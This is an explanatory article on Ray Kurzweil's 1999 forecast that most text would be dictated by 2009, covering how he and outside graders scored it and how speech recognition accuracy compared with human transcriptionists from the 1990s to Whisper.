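# Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that most text would be dictated by 2009

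## What Kurzweil predicted and when it was due

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would produce most written text by speaking to a computer instead of typing. The book, written for general readers, covers the future of computing over the next hundred years, with a chapter each for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The dictation forecast is on the first page of the 2009 chapter. In 2009 people still typed most of what they wrote. Kurzweil conceded in October 2010 that dictation did not account for most text, but he graded the prediction "partially correct". Outside graders have usually called it false.

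### The wording

The forecast takes up two sentences, written like the rest of the chapter as if 2009 had already arrived. "The majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition", Kurzweil wrote, meaning dictation software, "but keyboards are still used". He called the software "very accurate, far more so than the human transcriptionists" of a few years earlier. A transcriptionist is a person paid to type up recorded speech, such as a doctor's spoken notes. The two sentences contain three statements, and each can come true or fail without the others:

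- People create most text with dictation software (the usage claim).
- People still use keyboards.
- The software is far more accurate than the transcriptionists whom people employed until a few years before (the accuracy claim).

The statement about keyboards was a safe one, and it mainly helps clarify the usage claim. Kurzweil expected people to dictate more than half of all text, but not all of it. He expected keyboards to have only a small role, though. On the same page, he wrote that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he listed "the occasional keyboard" among the accessories that would connect wirelessly.

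Kurzweil did not define "text" or specify whether he meant a majority of words or of documents, whether a short message typed on a phone counts, or whether the forecast covers the whole world or mainly the United States. The usage claim was clearly deliberate, though, because he made it three times. The timeline at the back of the book repeats it in nearly the same words but without the remarks on keyboards and accuracy. The passage on schools applies it to students, who work with their computers mainly by voice and with a pencil-shaped pointing device: "Keyboards still exist, but most textual language is created by speaking." He said only that professional authors "use voice-activated word processing", without giving a share. When Kurzweil (2010) reviewed his record in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he reprinted the two original sentences as a single prediction under a heading about most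 text and gave them a single grade.

Several of Kurzweil's other forecasts for 2009 also relied on speech recognition. He expected "language user interfaces", programs that combine speech recognition with some understanding of what the speaker wants, to be everywhere and to handle simple purchases and enquiries. He expected people to commonly use translating telephones, which would let an English speaker and a Japanese speaker talk with each hearing their own language. He also predicted that deaf people would carry "listening machines" that display other people's speech as they talk, and that doctors would consult medical databases by voice. *'Human' machines*, The Christian Science Monitor's March 1999 review of the book, put the translating telephone first in its list of predictions.

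Kurzweil hedged his prediction about translating telephones with a joke. Each of these chapters ends in a dialogue with an imaginary reader called Molly, and in the 2009 chapter she complains that the telephones are "constantly screwing up". She doesn't complain about dictation in this way.

Kurzweil went further in the chapter on 2019, where he wrote that "Keyboards are rare, although they still exist" and that people interact with computers mostly through gestures and spoken conversation. So he saw 2009 as roughly the midpoint of a shift from typing to speech, with dictation already more common and keyboard use declining.

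### Dictation software when he wrote

Continuous speech recognition (CSR) is software that turns naturally flowing speech into text. Speakers leave no gaps between most of their words, so the program has to find where each word starts and ends while also identifying the words. Older dictation products used discrete speech recognition, which required users to pause briefly between words. The program then only had to match each burst of sound between pauses against a list of words.

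The length of that list is the program's vocabulary. A small vocabulary is enough for a worker calling out defects on a production line, but someone writing letters needs many thousands of words, and each added word is another that the program can confuse. Voices also differ, so early systems were trained on one person at a time. In 1989, the Christian Science Monitor's *Voice-Recognition Systems Boom* reported that users trained small-vocabulary systems by spending about ten minutes repeating words the computer flashed on the screen. Engineers call a system that doesn't need this training "speaker-independent".

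In his timeline's entry for 1987, Kurzweil noted that speech systems could offer only one of large vocabulary, continuous speech and speaker independence. In a February 1998 interview, *Q&A with Kurzweil’s Ray Kurzweil* (1998), he called the combination of all three "the grail" and said that personal computers had been powerful enough for continuous speech for only the past six months.

According to Kurzweil's own timeline, the first continuous dictation program was NaturallySpeaking, which the Boston-area company Dragon Systems released in 1997. IBM's ViaVoice followed the same year. In 1998, the company Kurzweil had founded released Voice Xpress Plus, which also accepted spoken commands in ordinary language. When he finished the book, dictation without pauses had been on sale for personal computers for about a year, and he expected it to overtake typing within about eleven more years.

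### A forecaster with a product to sell

Kurzweil founded Kurzweil Applied Intelligence in 1982 to build what Kurzweil (1999) called "a voice activated word processor". According to Time's 1986 profile *Can We Talk?*, his first machine had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and took two and a half minutes to print each one. Kurzweil was then preparing a successor, the VoiceWriter, for release that October. It was meant to recognize up to 10,000 words and print them at speaking speed, and he hoped it would be his first commercial hit. Time reported that his ventures had sold $10 million worth of goods the year before but were not yet profitable, though Xerox and Wang Laboratories had invested $6.5 million in the company.

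The large vocabulary arrived, perhaps somewhat late. In February 1987 Elektor's *Its Master's Voice* was still describing a system that learned 1,000 words from one speaker. Kurzweil's company had sold 400 of these systems. In March 1988 a reader's letter in the Los Angeles Times, *In Recognition* (1988), credited the company with the first commercial system of 5,000 to 10,000 words and with 15 percent of the voice recognition market. The letter reads as if a friend of the company wrote it, so the market share figure deserves some caution. Pen-Based Computing's *Speech Recognition on Handhelds Getting Nearer (but not yet)* (1994) reported the company's move to ordinary desktop machines that year with Kurzweil VOICE for Windows, which let people dictate text into Windows programs.

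Lernout & Hauspie, a Belgian speech technology company, bought the business in 1997, and the book's timeline lists it as that company's dictation division. Kurzweil still had ties to the company when he wrote the book. He calls Voice Xpress Plus "our latest product" and thanks Jo Lernout, one of the company's two founders, for reading the manuscript. He dictated part of the book with the program at around a hundred words a minute, though he said his writing went more slowly than that, "since I change my mind a lot".

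Kurzweil's background gives reasons both to trust his forecast and to doubt it. Few forecasters have known a technology so well from working on it, and he had seen speech recognition go from taking minutes per word to keeping up with speech. But he had also spent about sixteen years telling customers and investors that dictation was about to replace typing, and he was not a typical user, since he dictated with a new program made by his old company.

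### Earlier forecasts of the same thing

The 1999 prediction had more modest forerunners. In an essay that recounts the 1990s as if the decade were already over, Kurzweil wrote that in its first years text "began to be created" by voice, on word processors that took dictation. Taken literally, that came true, since discrete dictation systems were on sale and some people wrote with them. But a small number of users was enough to satisfy "began", and programs that accepted normal speech on a personal computer only went on sale several years after the essay's date.

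Kurzweil's first book on the future, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, dates from the 1980s. The passages from it that he reprinted in 2010 include the line "computers will type our letters and reports", from a description of office work in the next century, but none gives a date for dictation. The closest is a sketch of the ideal school computer, a laptop that understands spoken language and also has a keyboard and a track ball. He thought a suitable machine would go on sale around the end of the century and that schools would have adopted it widely by about 2010. Ten years later he kept roughly the same date for the classroom but added that students would produce most of their text by speaking.

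Others in the trade expected much the same. In 1987, Elektor wrote of the typists whom companies employed in typing pools: "Not many years from now, those typists will have been replaced by machines". In December 1994, *Kurzweil Improves VOICE for Windows*, an article in the newsletter Pen-Based Computing, conceded that the "real keyboard-killer" would be accurate speech recognition rather than the pen. Kurzweil added a share (most text) and a year (2009) to a hope that was already common in the business.

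### Why 2009

Kurzweil derived the year from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. The law holds that an evolutionary process builds on its own earlier results, so important advances come at ever shorter intervals, and he counts technology as such a process. He applied the law to computing power by plotting 49 machines built between 1900 and 1998 by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. He found growth that was exponential or slightly faster, with the doubling time shrinking from three years early in the century to one year at the end. Extending the curve, he projected that a $1,000 computer in 2009 would perform about a trillion calculations per second, and then asked what such a machine could do. He explained in the 2010 essay that he had first collected these figures to time his own inventions, since most inventions fail by coming too early or too late.

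Speech recognition suited this method up to a point. Kurzweil called it "hungry" for processor speed and memory, and his own products had kept pace with the curve. Their speed rose from one word every two and a half minutes in 1982 to a hundred words a minute in 1998, a 250-fold gain, or a doubling every two years, while their vocabulary also grew. That kind of extrapolation supports the accuracy claim to some degree, because a faster computer can compare more possible readings of the same sound. It gives much less support to the usage claim, because how much text people dictate also depends on whether they would rather speak than type, in an office or on a train, which a curve of calculations per dollar doesn't show.

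### The time span

The chapter is titled "2009", and its first section, on computers, begins "It is now 2009", so a generous reading gives the prediction until the last day of that year. In his review, Kurzweil argued for more time, saying that he had specified his predictions by decade.

It is less clear when Kurzweil made the prediction. He has said that he wrote the book in 1996 and 1997 and that it came out at the end of 1998. But the text cannot have been complete by 1997, because it covers products of 1998, and in the dialogue with Molly he refers to the time "when I wrote the book in 1998". Most likely he drafted much of it before 1998 and was still adding to it that year. The copyright page gives 1999 as the year of publication, and the jacket bears the number 0199, which looks like January 1999, though copies may well have reached shops a few weeks earlier.

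The difference matters little for judging the forecast. Kurzweil wrote the prediction eleven to thirteen years before it fell due, and the book came out ten to eleven years before. The accuracy claim fell due sooner. For people to have stopped using transcriptionists "a few years" before 2009, the software would have to have surpassed their accuracy by about 2005 or 2006, some seven years after the book appeared.

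## How Kurzweil and outside graders judged it

In January 2010, the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that looked wrong to him, including the dictation forecast. Kurzweil replied in a letter on 17 January, pointing to new dictation apps for mobile phones. He also wrote that he had made 108 predictions for 2009 and that it was unfair to single out seven.

John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, gave the letter's tally in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). Kurzweil counted 89 of his 108 predictions as entirely correct by the end of 2009 and another 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a few years. Together these made 102, or 94.4 percent. Of the other six, he called three partially correct, thought two were about ten years off, and admitted that one was just wrong,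 though he said it was tongue in cheek.

Kurzweil's complaint about selection is fair, because nobody can work out a forecaster's record from seven misses, but it doesn't show that any single forecast on the list was right. The verdict on dictation depends on choices a grader can make before looking at any evidence: how late a prediction may come true, how literally to take a word like "majority", whether to grade a passage whole or in pieces, and who gets the benefit of the doubt when the wording is unclear.

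### Kurzweil's two grades

Kurzweil published the full review promised in the letter as an essay in October 2010. He now counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 of them correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 percent, about eight points lower than in January. The number of partially correct predictions had risen from 3 to 17. This could have happened because he divided the same chapter into more predictions, so that weak statements were no longer graded together with strong ones, or because he graded more strictly. It isn't possible to tell which from the totals.

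Kurzweil graded the dictation forecast, item 14 in the section on computers, "Partially correct". He argued that people had a reason to want dictation because they were moving to pocket-sized computers without easy-to-use keyboards. Until recently, he said, phones had lacked both the computing power to recognize a large vocabulary and a good enough connection to let a server do the work. He wrote that in November 2009 many people still thought such dictation on a phone was far off. A month later, Dragon Dictation, from the software company Nuance, was among the most popular free iPhone apps, and Google's Mobile App had become popular on several makes of phone.

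The app is good evidence of technical progress, because it offered for free the combination Kurzweil had called "the grail" in 1998 (a large vocabulary, continuous speech and no training for each speaker). It is weak evidence for the usage claim. Its popularity in its first days shows that people downloaded it, but not how much they wrote with it, and an app released in December could hardly have changed how people wrote in 2009. Kurzweil conceded in the same entry that dictation did not account for the majority of text, though he expected it to become increasingly common. The entry also quotes the accuracy claim, but he offered no evidence for it, such as a comparison of error rates, and did not mention transcriptionists again.

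Sixteen pages later, in the section on education, Kurzweil graded nearly the same forecast again, this time as worded in the book's passage on schools. He marked it "Wrong", one of only three such grades in the set. His comments are about consumers in general, not students. He wrote that millions of people used Nuance's Dragon Dictate but did not create most text that way. He thought this would probably still be true in several years, though the prediction "may plausibly become the case within ten years".

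The sentence about schools and item 14 both combine the usage claim with the remark about keyboards, but item 14 also includes the accuracy claim. Kurzweil graded item 14 "partially correct" and the sentence about schools "wrong". If he applied the same standard to both, he gave no credit for the remark about keyboards, and the partial credit must come from the accuracy claim, for which he gave no evidence. Otherwise, he graded item 14 more leniently. In either case, he gave the usage claim without the accuracy claim the same grade as his critics did. Neither "partially correct" nor "wrong" counts towards his 86 percent, so the choice between them doesn't affect that figure.

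Kurzweil wrote in the entry that Nuance "used to be Kurzweil Computer Products", his first major company. According to the company profile *Kurzweil Technologies, Inc*, that company developed software that recognized printed letters in any typeface, and then a machine that read aloud to blind people. Kurzweil's dictation company was Kurzweil Applied Intelligence, and the Dragon name goes back to its competitor Dragon Systems. Nuance may well descend from Kurzweil Computer Products through later sales and mergers, but that wouldn't make the iPhone app's dictation software a descendant of his own work.

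### A few years' grace

Kurzweil's best argument is that he made his predictions by decade, so it is unreasonable to mark one wrong for coming true a year or two late. He added that his critics were saying he was off by decades or centuries, not just a few years, or that the things he predicted would never happen.

He illustrated this with a bet he made in 2002 with the computing pioneer Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a human judge can't tell it from a person in conversation. In a film Kurzweil was making, the computer fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil accepted that Kapor would then win the money, but asked whose vision of the future would have been correct.

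This is a reasonable point for someone deciding whether to take a forecaster's general picture seriously. It also suits predictions that follow a measurable curve. Kurzweil had expected the top supercomputers of 2009 to perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second, and in 2010 IBM was building one for 2012. A critic called that prediction "laughably wrong", which seems harsh for a delay of about three years. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher who organized the largest outside grading, allowed the same two extra years that Kurzweil wanted because, as he wrote in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013), Kurzweil seemed to have forced many predictions into a ten-year format.

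Kurzweil took up forecasting to time his own inventions, and Rennie used that against him in IEEE Spectrum, arguing that a company that launches a product based on a forecast can fail even if the forecast comes true later. Kurzweil had also presented his dates as cautious, telling his imaginary reader Molly in the book's 2009 chapter that his predictions were "fairly conservative". Rad Geek People's Daily's *Claim Chowder* (2009) reprinted the chapter on the last day of that year.

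For dictation, the extra time makes no difference. Kurzweil gave 12 other predictions a grade that meant they were running slightly late, but he did not give it to this one. His essay mentions a product announcement from December 2010, so he was still revising it after October, but he did not change the grade. In March 2012, when the two extra years were over, he still defended the prediction only as "partially correct".

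A more generous grader might take "2009" to cover every year closer to 2009 than to 2019, which moves the deadline to 2014. That is probably still within the "several years" in which Kurzweil himself did not expect dictation to produce most text. His longest guess, ten years, leads to 2020, and the book predicted that keyboards would already be rare by then.

### What counts as text, and as a majority

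Kurzweil's March 2012 defence was a reply to Alex Knapp, who had reviewed a dozen of the 2009 predictions for Forbes and found most of them wrong. Knapp called the dictation prediction "not even close". Much of Kurzweil's reply appears in 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012). He suggested that Knapp had perhaps never seen people dictate text messages, instant messages and emails on their phones. He called this kind of dictation "very common". Knapp might be thinking only of formal documents, he wrote, but "Text is text", and even a question spoken to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, creates a text input.

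Kurzweil is right that nothing in the book limits the forecast to formal documents. But a definition of text broad enough to include dictated messages and questions to Siri must also include typed messages and web searches. The broad definition helps the forecast only if people dictate a larger share of these short texts than of long ones, and even then more than half of all text has to be dictated. Kurzweil gave no figure for the overall share. The "carefully researched" report he cited in support was his own 2010 essay, and The New Atlantis, commenting on the exchange, advised readers to be skeptical of it.

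Kurzweil can defend the prediction less easily by reinterpreting "majority" than by reinterpreting "text", partly because of how he defended other predictions. When a critic said that displays built into eyeglasses had not arrived, he replied that he had never said they would be the majority, "or even common". He defended his prediction about translating telephones on the ground that he had said they would be "commonly used", which is less than ubiquitous. If such differences in wording count in his favour in those cases, then his choice of the stronger word "majority" for dictation has to count against him.

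Rennie's general criticism was that Kurzweil switches between literal and loose readings as it suits him. Rennie wrote that Kurzweil complained of "myopic interpretations" of his words, yet defended his predictions by relying on precise wording and on creative meanings for everyday words. Rennie thought most of the predictions had so many loopholes that they were close to unfalsifiable. One of his examples was the claim that three-dimensional chips were in common use by 2009. Kurzweil stood by it, but a 2008 market survey expected such chips to make up only about 25 percent of the memory market by 2015 and 6 percent of the rest.

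This criticism only partly fits the dictation forecast. The word "text" leaves a loophole, but a forecast about a "majority" can clearly fail, and Kurzweil admitted that this one did. Rennie also quoted Anissimov, who had not yet seen Kurzweil "straight-up admit that he was wrong". The "Wrong" in the education section is such an admission, but it doesn't appear under item 14.

### The outside gradings

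Armstrong wanted several graders' opinions instead of one. He first graded ten randomly chosen predictions himself, including the dictation passage. He called it false, though he had found no proper data on usage and relied on never having seen anyone dictate a document. He then split the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and looked for volunteers on the forum LessWrong and Reddit's futurology page. Eighteen people signed up, and nine of them graded statements. Each received the statements in a different random order and marked as many as they liked on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false.

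Armstrong told volunteers to decide what a word such as "most" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and whether that reader could have profited from believing the prediction. They were not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. His example was the prophecy "Two mighty towers will fall", which seems to describe the September 11 attacks only to someone who already knows about them. But he also told them not to mark a statement down for being obvious, so "Computers will get faster" would count as true.

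In *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013), Armstrong reported that 42 percent of the volunteers' 531 marks were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. For separate volunteers on the website Youtopia, who could choose which statements to mark, the figures were 30 and 57 percent. The two groups had nearly the same instructions but differed by twelve points on the share of true marks, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on either figure. Both shares are far below the 86 percent Kurzweil gave himself, and Armstrong concluded that he was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

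These are totals, and Armstrong's two posts don't break them down by statement. Even a breakdown would provide little evidence about the dictation prediction, because 531 marks across 172 statements average about three per statement.

Dan Luu, who compared the records of well-known futurists in 2022, objected to adding up all the marks because the total does not show what share of predictions came true. He preferred to average the marks for each prediction first. In Armstrong's later project on Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, 12 percent of the marks were "true", but only 3 of 105 predictions had an average that rounded to "true".

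Luu also objected that the 2009 project had too few raters and that they skipped questions arbitrarily. Luu describes eight raters and 506 marks and says that Armstrong marked every statement, but Armstrong credits a volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, with that and reports only three marks out of order. If the volunteers followed their random lists, the total is a fair but rough estimate of how an average statement did. Luu is still right that the total can't show whether any particular prediction came true.

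Luu's own grading produced the lowest score. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions when praising his "stunning 86% accuracy rate", so Luu graded that list. He read each prediction as written, counted a near miss as a miss, required every part of a compound prediction to be true and left out predictions too vague to judge. Kurzweil scored 4 out of 59 (7 percent), or 7 out of 62 with some arguable cases added. The list includes predictions for 2019 and other years, so Luu's score is not directly comparable with Armstrong's 42 percent.

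Luu lists the dictation forecast in shortened form, as "Most text will be created using speech recognition technology", omitting the parts about keyboards and transcriptionists. It counts as a miss under his rules because Kurzweil conceded that it had not happened.

### One passage or three statements

Armstrong's volunteers disagreed about how to divide a passage. In the discussion below Armstrong's results, one complained about two statements on roads. Kurzweil had predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer had marked the first false and the second true, but felt the second was only trivially true. Another reader replied that "A, though B" asserts both A and B, so each deserves its own mark. A third thought the remark about local roads only clarified the first statement and added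 almost no information.

The phrase "But keyboards are still used" raises the same problem. The table shows the grades each grader's rules would give the three statements in the dictation passage, first separately and then as one block, assuming the accuracy claim was false for 2009. That assumption is consistent with the measurements in the next section. Kurzweil himself gave the grades shown for the usage claim and the block, and Armstrong himself graded the block "false". The other entries follow from the rules.

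| What is graded | Kurzweil's rules | Armstrong's rules | Luu's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People dictate most text | Wrong | False | Miss |
| People still use keyboards | Correct | True | Hit |
| The software is far more accurate than transcriptionists | Wrong | False | Miss |
| All three as one block | Partially correct | False | Miss |

When its three claims are graded separately, the passage scores one out of three under every set of rules, always for the claim about keyboards. Armstrong and Luu give it no credit as a single prediction. Grading claims separately therefore helps a forecaster who surrounds a bold claim with safe ones. Luu also found that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be boring. This weakens the case of people who excuse his misses because his predictions are so bold, since that excuse works only if some of the correct ones are bold too.

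Splitting item 14 into three separate items would hardly change Kurzweil's own total. He would have 128 correct or essentially correct predictions out of 149, which is still 86 percent, but the number he graded wrong would rise from three to five. Averaging the separate marks would not be very informative. On Armstrong's scale, where 1 is true and 5 is false, marks of 5, 1 and 5 average 3.7, between "cannot decide" and "weakly false", although none of the three statements is hard to decide.

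Extending the deadline to the end of 2011 doesn't change any result in the table. Reading "majority" as "common" would make the usage claim true, if Kurzweil's description of phone users in 2012 is right. Two of the three statements would then be correct, and "partially correct" would be a fair grade for the block. For a grade of "correct", the software would also have to be far more accurate than human typists.

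## Whether the software became more accurate than human transcriptionists

Kurzweil gave no error rates for his accuracy claim, but researchers have measured the accuracy of speech software since before his book came out, and some have tested people on the same recordings. The results depend mainly on the kind of speech.

### Word error rate

Researchers score a transcript by comparing it with a careful record of what the speaker said. They count the words that the transcript gets wrong (substitutions), leaves out (deletions) or adds (insertions). NIST's *ASR Metrics*, a slide from the US standards institute that ran the main public tests, gives the formula, which amounts to:

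Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a medical note in which the doctor said "The patient disagreed with this recommendation" and the software printed "The patient did agree with this recommendation". That is one substitution ("agree" for "disagreed") and one insertion ("did") in six spoken words, so the error rate is (1 + 0 + 1) / 6, or 33 percent. The formula counts all words equally, so two errors with "a" and "the" would have given the same rate without reversing the meaning.

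Studies use different scoring rules, for example on contractions, so small gaps between their error rates are weak evidence of a difference in accuracy. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, describes a system whose error rate fell from 10.18 to 6.43 percent when researchers scored it under different rules.

The kind of speech matters more to the error rate. People who are dictating speak alone into a nearby microphone, try to speak clearly and say the punctuation aloud. Older programs had also adapted to the user's voice. People on the telephone hesitate, start again and interrupt each other, and the software may never have processed their voices before. Broadcast news falls in between. The Cambridge University Engineering Department explains that the software has to cope with unknown speakers, background noise and music. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus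 and colleagues, 1998) reported a lowest error rate of 13.5 percent in NIST's broadcast test, down from 16.2 percent a year earlier. An error rate for conversation therefore can't be used to judge how well dictation works, or vice versa.

### The dispute over progress by 2009

In *Rest in Peas* (May 2010), the writer Robert Fortner argued that the software's accuracy had stopped improving in 2001 at about 80 percent, while people reached up to 98 percent. He based this on a chart of NIST's results and wrote that more data and computing power had made no difference. This directly challenged Kurzweil, whose method assumed that faster computers would keep improving the software.

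Jeff Foley of Nuance replied in a comment, which kmaclean (2010) quoted at length in *Rest in Peas*, a forum post named after the essay. Foley objected that Fortner had not defined the task. Dragon takes dictation from one person at a close microphone, and Foley said it did far better than 80 percent at that. It was not meant for conversations between several people, which he said other technologies were "still tackling".

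Fortner also chose his evidence selectively. A reader of the economics blog EconLog (2010) pointed out that Fortner's curve ended in 2002, while another NIST curve for conversation showed improvement through 2004. Fortner was wrong to call 2002 the last year of such testing, because NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests on telephone conversations in 2003 and 2004 and on meetings until 2009.

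Speech recognition software plateaued in the mid-2000s at an error rate of around 15 percent on Switchboard, a standard collection of recorded phone calls, according to *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017). *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) cites error rates for people transcribing similar calls of 4.1 to 4.5 percent when they work very carefully and 9.6 percent when they work quickly. So the claim that software would be more accurate than human transcriptionists was false for conversation in 2009.

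The software came much closer to human accuracy on dictation than on other speech. *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, a 2010 post by the programmer Jeff Atwood on his blog Coding Horror, gives an example of each. YouTube's automatic captions turned a lecturer's "Light exerts force on matter" into "like the search for some matter", a word error rate of 100 percent even though the last word is right. When Mike Bliss read a 63-word poem to his computer, the software got about a quarter of the words wrong in 2004 but only two wrong in 2008, after five minutes of voice training.

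Nuance claimed 99 percent accuracy for version 9 of NaturallySpeaking. The columnist David Pogue, in *Talk to the Machine*, reported 99.9 percent from his own test in December 2010, though he said the software was still no use for phone calls and interviews. His figure is the best evidence for Kurzweil from around the deadline, but it comes from one person's test, and he didn't compare the software with a transcriptionist working from the same recording.

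### How neural networks ended the plateau

Until about 2010, most speech software combined several statistical models (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*). The software cut the sound into very short slices and reduced each to a list of numbers. A hidden Markov model represented each speech sound as a chain of states, with probabilities for staying in one state or moving to the next. This let the software match both a slow "no" and a quick one. A Gaussian mixture model, which adds together many bell-shaped curves, estimated how well each slice fitted each state.

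A separate language model estimated which words were likely to occur together. In Fortner's example, "serve as the inspiration" is ten times more likely than the similar-sounding "serve as the installation". The program then searched for the words W with the highest value of:

P(sound | W) × P(W)

This is the probability of the sound given those words, multiplied by the probability of the words themselves.

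The Gaussian mixture was a weak point. Hinton and colleagues compare its task to describing points close to the surface of a sphere. A suitable formula can do this with only a few numbers, but a mixture of bell-shaped curves needs a great many. Speech is similar, they argue, because a speaker produces it by varying a fairly small number of things, while the recording contains hundreds of numbers.

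A neural network, which learns layers of patterns from examples, can take in several slices at once and estimate the probability of each state. Between about 2009 and 2012, groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM got deep networks to do this. Researchers had tried it two decades earlier with a single hidden layer, but lacked the computers and training methods for deeper networks. The later groups trained the layers one at a time on unlabelled sound, then adjusted the whole network to predict the states. The network replaced the Gaussian mixture, but the systems kept the hidden Markov model.

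Error rates soon fell on the conversations Fortner had written about. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), Seide, Li and Yu cut the error rate on one set of phone calls from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. In *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015), IBM's Saon, Kuo and colleagues reached 8.0 percent on Switchboard, about half the plateau rate.

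Researchers then began replacing the chain of separate models with one large network. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) describes one that the Chinese company Baidu trained on 11,940 hours of English speech to turn sound directly into letters. A language model still helped it choose between possible texts. Each tenfold increase in training speech cut errors by about 40 percent. Neural networks could make use of more data and computing power, though Fortner may have been right that these did little for the older models.

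Baidu's researchers also paid crowd workers to transcribe the test recordings and kept the better of two attempts at each clip. The software made fewer errors than the workers on three of four tests of people reading aloud, including one set of newspaper articles (3.6 against 5.0 percent). The workers did better on all four groups of accents, though only barely on Indian English, and made about half as many errors as the software on speech recorded in real noise (11.8 against 21.8 percent).

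### Human parity on the telephone

In October 2016, Microsoft announced that its software had matched professional transcribers on telephone conversations. To measure human performance, Xiong and colleagues had slipped the test recordings into a transcription company's weekly workload. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected the transcript. The test used Switchboard calls, in which strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome calls, in which friends and relatives talk freely.

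Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM suspected that people could do better (*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, 2017). Their contractor picked three transcribers with good records. Each took 12 to 14 times the length of the recordings to complete a first pass, and a senior transcriber then checked their work.

| Transcript | Switchboard errors | CallHome errors |
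|---|---|---|
| Professionals doing routine work (Microsoft's test) | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's 2016 software | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Best transcriber after checking (IBM's test) | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's 2017 software | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Microsoft's August 2017 software | 5.1% | not given |

Parity on CallHome was "a distant dream" by IBM's measure. Saon and colleagues noticed that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data, which could have given the software an unfair advantage. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, replied for Microsoft that the other four speakers were probably just harder to understand, since the human transcribers also did worse on them by almost the same margin.

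Much of the difference between the two human error rates seems to come from effort and context. IBM's transcribers could hear whole conversations, while Microsoft's worked from short separate segments, as Microsoft's software did. IBM also reported the score of the transcriber who did best on the test itself. Stolcke and Droppo trace the older 4 percent figure for human error to a "personal communication" with no published data behind it.

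Kurzweil was writing about people doing ordinary paid work, so Microsoft's figure for routine transcription seems the fairer comparison. The software matched that figure in 2016, and by August 2017 it made about 14 percent fewer errors on Switchboard, which made it more accurate but not "far more" accurate.

### Doctors' dictation

The study by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to Kurzweil's claim because it covers dictation and medical transcriptionists. They took 217 notes that 144 doctors had dictated in 2016 at two American health care organizations. Nuance's medical software produced a first draft of each note, a transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers checked all three versions against the original recording.

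The software's drafts had an error rate of 7.4 percent. The rate fell to 0.4 percent after transcriptionists corrected the drafts, and was 0.3 percent in the signed notes. Before correction, 64 percent of the notes contained an error that could have affected a patient's care, compared with 15 percent afterwards. In one draft, the software had replaced Rapamune, which prevents transplant rejection, with verapamil, a heart drug.

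The transcriptionists started from the software's draft, so the comparison isn't purely between people and software. The researchers also consulted the corrected notes when preparing their reference transcripts, which may have made the transcriptionists look slightly better. Neither point is likely to explain an almost eighteenfold difference. Seven years after Kurzweil's deadline, transcriptionists still had to correct the output of commercial software.

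At the 99 percent accuracy Nuance claimed, dictation software would make more than twice as many errors as the corrected notes contained. At Pogue's 99.9 percent, it would make fewer errors than the notes contained, but the doctors' results suggest that his test was a poor guide to the software's accuracy at work.

### From Whisper to 2026

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Many of the transcripts were imperfect. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, a survey of the field, credits the size and variety of the training data for Whisper's ability to handle noise, accents and different speaking styles.

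Radford and colleagues also explain why some earlier results looked superhuman. By 2021 the best software had an error rate of 1.4 percent on a test of clearly read audiobooks, compared with 5.8 percent for Baidu's crowd workers. But the software had trained on similar audiobook recordings, while the workers had not practiced on them. Models that matched a person on audiobooks made about twice as many errors as that person on other recordings.

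OpenAI tested Whisper without training it on each test's own data. Its word error rate was 2.7 percent on audiobooks but 13.8 percent on the Switchboard telephone conversations, where Microsoft's specially trained system had reached 5.1 percent five years earlier. In recorded meetings, Whisper's error rate was 16.9 percent with headset microphones and 36.4 percent with a single distant microphone.

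Radford and colleagues also sent 25 recordings, including broadcasts, phone calls and meetings, to professional transcription services. The four services that used only people were more accurate than Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point. A fifth, where people worked with software, was 1.15 points more accurate than Whisper. So in 2022, general-purpose software was slightly less accurate than professionals on varied English recordings.

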